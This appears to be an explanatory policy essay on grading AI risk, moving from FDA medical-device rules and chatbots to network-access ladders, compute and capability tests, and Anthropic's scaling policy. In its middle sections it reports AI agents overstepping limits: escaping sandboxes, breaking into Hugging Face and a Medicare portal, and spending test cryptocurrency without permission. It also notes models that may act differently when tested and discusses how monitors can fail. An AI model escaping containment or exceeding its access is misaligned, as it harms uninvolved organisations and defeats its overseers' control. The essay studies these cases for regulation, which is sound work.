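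Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It gave the correct negative result to 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. After the researchers corrected for deliberately recruiting people at higher risk, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. The software therefore gave 25 people with the disease an instruction to come back in a year and referred 65 people who did not need it. The share of referrals that are unnecessary rises when the disease is less common among the patients tested. At the uncorrected sensitivity and specificity, if only 10% of patients had the disease, slightly more than half of all referrals would be unnecessary.

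Two months earlier, the FDA had granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, which looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. The developer, Viz.ai, submitted a retrospective study of 300 scans that compared the software with two neuroradiologists. Stroke is far more urgent than retinopathy, but the hospital still read each scan as usual, so a stroke that ContaCT missed could be diagnosed in the ordinary way, whereas nobody else was going to look for a case that IDx-DR missed. Both devices went into class II, and both arguably belong in category III of the matrix, so neither grade captures this difference. Autonomy probably explains much of the extra evidence for IDx-DR, although the FDA was also judging different diseases and different kinds of benefit.

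### Intended use and the chatbot gap

A general-purpose chatbot can discuss almost any disease, while IDx-DR could do only one thing. Yet the chatbot may need no medical review, because American and European law treat software as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In the EU, the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising determine that intention. The FDA can look beyond the maker's claims. A law-firm bulletin, JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, warns that a product's functionality can also bring it under the agency's oversight if it appears to make clinical decisions.

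MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it let users connect their medical records but said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Some of a company's products may need FDA review while others don't. Dexcom sells regulated glucose sensors, and in 2024 it added a generative AI feature that gives users personalised wellness advice. The company said the feature needed no submission to the FDA.

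There is a good case for classifying software by intended use. A regulator can test software only against a stated job. The sensitivity of IDx-DR can be interpreted because the manufacturer specified the disease, the camera and the patients, and no comparable figure exists for a system that people may ask anything. A rule based on the ability to diagnose would also cover every strong general model, including one that a school uses to mark essays, and perhaps search engines.

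A model's medical knowledge is also a poor predictor of how well people do when they use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Working alone, three language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever methods they liked. A regulator who tested only the models would have badly overestimated how well they worked as a product. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for facts that a worried person leaves out.

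But the maker chooses what to claim about its product. Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same model. One tests its chatbot on chest pain and advertises the results, so it takes on the duties of a device manufacturer. The other labels its chatbot "for information only" and takes on none of them, although users may ask both chatbots about chest pain. The more careful company therefore has higher compliance costs. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health, and a researcher's testimony to an FDA committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. When a maker knows that large numbers of people rely on its product for medical decisions, its disclaimer is weak evidence of what the product is for. A regulator could keep intended use as the basis for testing and also require testing when medical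 use is widespread and foreseeable.

### The FDA's 2026 guidance

In January 2026 the FDA widened the range of software that needs no review. A 2016 statute excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must explain its recommendation well enough that the professional need not rely mainly on it. Software for patients fails the third condition, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to functions for patients and caregivers that meet the definition of a device.

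*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes how the FDA relaxed its approach to tools that give a professional one specific recommendation instead of a list. Under the 2022 guidance, such a tool was a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. It applies the same leniency to some risk scores. A tool may predict a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review, but it needs review if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA did not specify a cutoff between those two time frames, and it can withdraw its leniency at any time.

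Under the new guidance on wellness products, a maker's claims matter even more. In an earlier warning letter to Whoop, which sells a wearable that estimates blood pressure, the FDA had argued that a blood-pressure reading is medical regardless of what the company says about it. The FDA now accepts that a non-invasive wearable can estimate blood pressure or blood glucose as a wellness product if the maker avoids disease claims and meets other conditions. The product may suggest that a user see a professional but may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the added clarity but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, especially for risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

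The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is closer to the international matrix, though it is not guidance and changes no policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid with two axes. The first is what the AI does, from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on adjusting insulin is high even though it is only advice. An AI that autonomously prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that autonomously ordered clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Unlike the older matrix, this grid has a separate place for autonomy.

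The FDA would then test the finished product somewhat as medical schools test doctors. It would start with benchmarks for skills such as recognising emergencies, calculating doses and staying within scope, then move to trials in increasingly realistic settings where the risk warrants them. The agency's reason is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for conventional testing. These tests would be a minimum rule and would measure capability much more directly than the device classes do.

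The FDA's discussion paper leaves the chatbot gap open. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a device's position on the grid, but a maker that disclaims any medical purpose may never have to place its product on the grid at all. Covington objects in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper does not help developers decide whether a product is a device, and that the grid has no clear relation to classes I, II and III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the framework to exclude tools outside the statutory definition of a device. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

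### Language models in authorised devices

Accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a device built on a large language model. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. After the August paper, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI device.

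Both statements may be defensible. The FDA's decision summary describes voice and text conversation but doesn't mention a language model, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose within limits that the clinician enters. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A pre-approved plan allows some later changes to the app, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic. Innolitics concludes that the main danger is the model passing on wrong facts rather than inventing a dose. For example, if the model recorded a glucose reading of 90 as 190, a correct algorithm could recommend more insulin to someone who needed less.

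This design confines the model to a small part of a more consequential product, much as a flight controller can keep a drone within fixed limits whatever the onboard model outputs. It doesn't show that the FDA would let a language model choose treatment. In Europe, Prof. Valmed, a German assistant that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions, obtained a class IIb certificate in 2025. In November 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to software that drafts radiology reports with a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to several tasks), according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation offers faster contact with reviewers but does not permit sale.

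American states regulate who may practise medicine, so an AI that does a doctor's work may need their permission as well. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt how far the FDA's authority extends over such systems. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state temporarily relaxed its own rules to allow this. The trial covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances and injections, including insulin. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs before the system handles that group alone.

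Utah thus decides drug by drug what the AI may renew and gives it more autonomy as evidence builds up, without grading the model's general capability. A renewal is a much narrower decision than a first prescription because a doctor has already chosen the drug. The state can waive its own licensing rules but not federal device law. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA had authorised it.

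### Recalls of AI devices

If the classes sort risk well, devices that need little evidence should rarely fail. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function for 44. Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls (43.4%) within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices overall.

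Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of private ones. They made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be one reason. Large companies may also have more users to notice faults and larger departments to report them.

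The study's 43.4% figure is weaker evidence about early failure than it appears. Many of the devices were recent, so there had been less time for late recalls. The researchers also counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, which means one fault shared by several products could count several times. They relied on public summaries, so a company that tested its device but published nothing would appear not to have tested it.

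A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a smaller and less certain link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Devices with no information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Better trials before launch would not prevent every recall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence* attributes a substantial share of recalls to software changes.

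Neither study can establish whether the classes sort risk well. Nearly all of the devices that Lee and colleagues examined came through the 510(k) route, which mostly serves class II, and they did not compare recall rates between classes. Their result is better evidence that risk varies within one route according to how well makers tested their devices. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a company may withdraw a product before it hurts anyone, and a harmful product may stay on sale because nobody traces the injuries to it. To test the classes, researchers would need injuries per use in each class, adjusted for how ill the patients were. They would also need the same figures for general chatbots, which have no device recalls because their makers never registered them as devices.

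## Deciding what an AI agent may reach on a network

To grade the risk of an AI agent with a network connection, a regulator has to look at which systems the agent can reach and what it can do there, because it can harm organisations that never bought it and do not know it is running. Drone categories and medical device classes apply to products with a known place of use, where the people at risk are usually beneath the aircraft or using the medical software.

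### A ladder of network access

One way to grade network access is to divide it into seven levels, each of which usually allows everything the lower levels do.

| Rung | Harm that becomes possible | How a rule can specify the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No connection | Bad advice or faulty code, if a person acts on it | No network link, and a checked procedure for moving files in and out |
| 2. Read-only retrieval | Answers based on false or planted text; private data disclosed in search terms | A stored copy of the material, or a service that accepts only queries |
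| 3. Approved destinations | Misuse of any function that those sites offer | A list of addresses and permitted actions, with a block on all others |
| 4. Open browsing | Spam, harassment or attacks on any public website | Forbidden actions, limits on the rate of requests, and logs |
| 5. Authenticated accounts | Messages in the user's name; theft or deletion of private records | A separate identity for the agent, with named permissions and an expiry date |
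| 6. Payments and administrator rights | Loss of money; changes to other people's access or to the agent's own limits | A cap on total spending, and a second person's approval for changes to access |
| 7. Industrial control systems | Damaged equipment, power or water cuts, injuries | Read-only links by default, a permitted range for each command, and independent safety equipment |

The biggest change for a regulator comes between rungs 3 and 4. Up to rung 3, the operator lists what the agent may do and blocks everything else. An inspector can check a list of 20 addresses in an afternoon. With open browsing, the operator has to list what the agent may not do, and nobody can write down every harmful action possible on the web.

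An agent with read-only access can still disclose private information and be manipulated by what it reads. If it looks up a patient's name and rare diagnosis on an outside search engine, it discloses both. The pages it reads may also contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). Such an instruction can spoil an answer on rung 2, but could trigger a payment on rung 6.

Suppose a university wants an agent to order laboratory supplies. It could give the agent a stored copy of the catalogues, access to three suppliers' websites, and an account of its own with each supplier. A limit of $200 per purchase would still allow 50 purchases in an hour, so the university would also need a daily limit. The agent would not need administrator rights on the university's systems. With those rights, it could raise the daily limit itself.

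The order of the access levels is only a default. For example, an account on a hobby forum is less dangerous than open browsing by an agent that is good at hacking. The levels also describe only the access that an operator has granted. A weak agent will probably stay within its level, but a strong one may be able to reach a higher level without permission.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes such limits for the company's own models in three stages: research, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment to the public. The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

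During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access, in isolated computing environments behind network barriers. It looks for weaknesses in the barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape. Monitors track all activity by frontier research models. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. When a central system called Control Room receives an order to halt a job, it cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from frontier research models also stops.

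Models used by staff have far more access. They can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to a Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That is a jump from rung 1 to at least rung 5 on the ladder. OpenAI acknowledges that the danger changes considerably at this point. It first tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, partly by replaying records of real work done with Codex, its programming agent. It then relies less on isolation and more on alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend), automated filters and monitoring.

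Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and reviews the alerts that monitors raised while staff used the model. Outside parties also test its most capable models. After release, its investigators look for customers who misuse a model, sometimes by combining evidence from several accounts.

Research models have the least access even though they may be no more capable than the models that staff use. 日本時事新聞 gives OpenAI's reasons. Research models have not finished the safety training and reviews that a release requires. Researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than the public can, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI combined to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

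The stages therefore depend mainly on how much evidence OpenAI has about a model, which makes them closer to a minimum rule than a maximum rule. A model can start with no connection and gain access to the company's source code after passing review, without any change in its abilities. Capability affects the safeguards in other ways. For instance, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches the highest capability threshold. A law based on the stages could add steps that OpenAI's summary does not mention, such as a month in which a model may read source code but not change it.

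### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI introduced much of this arrangement after its earlier limits failed. In July 2026 it was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their full ability. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI thinks they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

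OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In August OpenAI began requiring a new monitoring system during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for all models at least as capable as its Sol model. The system adds about 20% to computing needs and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This is a maximum rule, because it adds a condition once a model is capable enough.

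An earlier breach, on 18 June, became public only in September. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the model was working on a health research task and opened both public and non-public files. Such a task would ordinarily need no more than open browsing, so the agent seems to have moved up at least one rung of access without permission. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks later. Its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The direct damage may therefore have been small, but OpenAI gave the portal's operators no warning to check for any during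 those 12 weeks.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another research model gained limited internet access during a training task and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case 3 minutes later. The agent still ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. In October it said it would no longer allow frontier models to use the internet during training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

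OpenAI has published a number of such cases. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. In one case, a model in training used, without permission, cryptocurrency that was intended for testing. These reports are evidence of what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI's limits fail, because the company chooses which ones to publish. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies, according to a headline that appears with Maundrill (2026), *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

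California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026), from the local news site Focal News, reports the state's claim that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these incidents. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was.

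California relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against activities that endanger or obstruct the community. Neither depends on how capable the models were or whether OpenAI had released them. The state's specific law on frontier AI was less useful. It requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but according to KQED, the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running in July.

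In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general had already called on OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. They wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated.

### Whether a law can rely on isolation

A law might require any model above a certain capability level to run only in an isolated environment. The July incident suggests that isolation does not work equally well for every model. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems is also more likely to find one in the system that contains it, so the law would rely most on isolation for the models most able to escape.

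The law would also have a timing problem, because a regulator needs a model's capability grade to decide how strictly the developer must contain it, but the developer has to run the model to find the grade. OpenAI left the escaped model unmonitored because it had underestimated the model's capability, and the model escaped during the test that would have corrected the estimate. It would be safer for regulators to treat every untested model as belonging in the highest grade, and to relax its containment only after the results are in. This would be expensive, since developers would have to apply their strictest controls to many models that turn out not to need them.

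A law that applies only when a company releases a product would have missed the Hugging Face, Medicare and September incidents, because all three involved research models. The UK's AI Security Institute says more generally in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, though it is not seeking to make any requirements compulsory. OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It believes structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says it is still working towards full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power.

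Defenders of isolation can reply that it doesn't need to be perfect. OpenAI says it layers several protections, so that if one fails another can prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone. If isolation fails in one run out of 100, and monitors miss one escape in 10, an unnoticed escape should happen once in 1,000 runs. The September incident supports this argument, because monitors found the problem within minutes and the only known contact was with a chatbot. In July, without monitoring, the agents attacked another company for about two and a half days, according to California's complaint.

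The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. In July they failed together, because OpenAI had underestimated the model and so had left it unmonitored in an environment that could not contain it. If the same mistake always disables both layers, one in 100 runs ends in an unnoticed escape, and the second layer adds no protection. A model may also learn to behave in ways that the monitors miss.

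OpenAI has some evidence that its monitoring is improving. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company replayed a small set of cases in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, and that the new controls caught far more of them. But OpenAI already knew about those cases, and catching them again is easier than catching a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

Even a monitor that notices every escape has to work fast enough. The harm is limited only if

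*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>,

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, decide to act and halt the model, and *t*<sub>harm</sub> is how long the agent needs to do serious damage. Control Room's 35 seconds are only *t*<sub>stop</sub>. In September, *t*<sub>detect</sub> was at most 15 minutes, and more than two hours passed between the start of the human review and the end of the run. OpenAI's automatic pause should remove most of that delay when a research model reaches the internet.

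The attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how much an agent could do during such delays. It involved more than 17,000 actions over two and a half days, an average of nearly five a minute. At that rate an agent could take about three actions in 35 seconds, 70 in 15 minutes and 700 in two and a half hours. Some accounts describe a shorter attack, which would mean a higher rate. Seventy actions may be too few to break into a well-defended company but plenty to copy a confidential file, and switching off the agent would not undo the copying.

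Layered monitoring is therefore a good reason to keep an isolation requirement in law, but not to accept a developer's assurance that its environment is isolated. A regulator could require that the strongest available models try to escape the environment, and that this test be repeated whenever a more capable model arrives. It could also set a maximum time from detection to shutdown, and a deadline for telling any outside organisation that an agent has entered its systems. That deadline would have been useful in Australia, and setting it does not require predicting how the next escape will happen.

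### Industrial control systems

On the top rung, monitoring may be too slow to help, because an agent that closes the wrong valve or opens a circuit breaker can cause damage in seconds. Governments already have guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as one of the leads.

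The agencies set out four principles for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The first is to understand the risks that AI brings to these systems. CISA gives two examples: process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. For instance, a model might learn how a pump behaves when new, then misjudge the pressure as the pump wears out.

Neither risk requires a very capable AI. A small model trained on one plant's data can drift as badly as a large one, and the operator has to check both. The agencies' advice focuses on how operators choose, govern and supervise AI, and does not set a capability level above which a model must be kept off a control network. This is reasonable for errors made by an AI that the operator deliberately installed, because the operator mainly needs to know how reliably it does its job, which a minimum rule addresses.

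The 2026 incidents suggest that a capable agent could also enter a network whose operator never gave it access. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had connected OpenAI's research models to its systems. A power company that banned every frontier model from its control network would still be exposed to a break-in by someone else's agent. Its defences would be the same as those against a human intruder, including separate networks and safety equipment that no software command can override. A maximum capability rule could help only if it also applied to the laboratory running the agent.

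## Grading the AI itself: compute, tests and company safety policies

Any rule that limits AI by capability needs a way to grade the model, whether the rule applies to a power company that uses the model or the laboratory that trains it. The three main methods are measuring the computation used in training, scoring the model on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), and testing it for specific dangerous capabilities. AI companies rely mostly on dangerous-capability tests, and their safety policies are the most detailed attempts so far to attach consequences to the results.

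### Training compute

Compute is the only one of these grades available before the model exists. For a language model, developers estimate it as *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold the EU uses for general-purpose models. The developer knows *N* and *D* when it plans the training run, so the grade takes almost no work to produce.

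But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, developers could match the model above two years later with an eighth of the compute, about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and stay well below the same threshold. Measuring training compute also leaves out what developers add after the main training run, such as tools or more time to reason. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can acquire abilities that one would not expect from its own compute.

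Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic used compute only to decide when to test a model, and graded it on the results. The company repeated its full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of improvements made once initial training was over. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so three times the computation used three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. If the estimate was somewhat wrong, a test would come early or late, but no model would gain or lose a permission on compute alone.

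### Benchmarks

A benchmark takes few resources to run once it is written, and it gives every model the same tasks. It needs at least a partly trained model, so its results arrive later than a compute estimate. Its two best-known weaknesses are saturation, when models score so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and contamination, when the answers were in a model's training data.

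OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company was worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this set than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Developers may train later models on descriptions of the flaws in the new set, which would make it out of date too.

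### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test examines whether a model can carry out or assist with a particular harmful task, such as breaking into a well-protected computer or developing a biological weapon. Testers usually switch off the model's safeguards and try to get the best performance they can, which takes specialists and time. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk, but the results were ambiguous. It adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

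Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but a weak result does not prove that it is safe. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

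Even complete failure on a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty about what a model can do. If a model fails all 20 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, an attacker who used the model to try ten such tasks would succeed at least once about 78% of the time.

Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that this may be more common than the company believes.

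Like OpenAI's July test, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute harmed outsiders. The institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

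Anthropic had similar trouble with tests that were supposed to be offline. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems because a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

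A regulator could make testing cheaper by using compute to decide which models to examine and benchmarks to decide which of those to send to specialists. The specialists would still need a secure place to work, and both filters could miss a weak model with unusual training.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The company left the higher levels largely undefined. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that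 keep the risk acceptable.

Biosafety levels match an organism and a procedure to a kind of room, with suitable airlocks, ventilation and protective clothing, much like a rule about where an AI may be deployed. Anthropic borrowed the rising scale of precautions but applied it mainly to the model's users and to the security of its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy. It did not create different levels for a chat window, a car and a factory.

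In October 2024 Anthropic separated capability thresholds from safety levels and began using the levels to refer only to groups of safeguards. It also replaced its pre-specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. By February 2026 it was becoming hard to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this relied on more subjective judgment than it would like.

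Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. It said its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It also thought one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for higher levels. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

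The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
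| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections, including filters on dangerous content | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous by using or stealing the model |
| Can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend the protections to more uses and warn policymakers about specific threats | Meet the same standard for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger weight security |
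| Has extensive sensitive access and could plausibly sabotage its users' work, with catastrophic results later | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Argue convincingly that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields such as AI, energy or weapons | Log all critical AI development and search the records for problems | Meet the standard even for state-backed users and the company's own chief executive |

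Anthropic describes the goals in its separate safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments, and it has met some of them early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, nearly three months before the deadline. The goal was for the system to match the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses.

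Reactions to the rewrite have been mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions expressly allowed this if other developers made no similar commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, favours honesty about constraints over promises that the company would not keep. But it warns that competitors may use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

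### A threshold met by models that do not exist yet

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to turn a capability into a grade. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before, or are about to, plausibly because of automated research and in a way likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year, because two years of progress would fit into one.

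The company revised this definition in April and July 2026. Under the July version, AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be far slower without it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company itself had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that it relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The two statements are compatible because the definition includes expected progress. But a grade based on expected progress describes a company's research programme, so it would not help an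 inspector decide whether Mythos 5.2 may control a particular machine.

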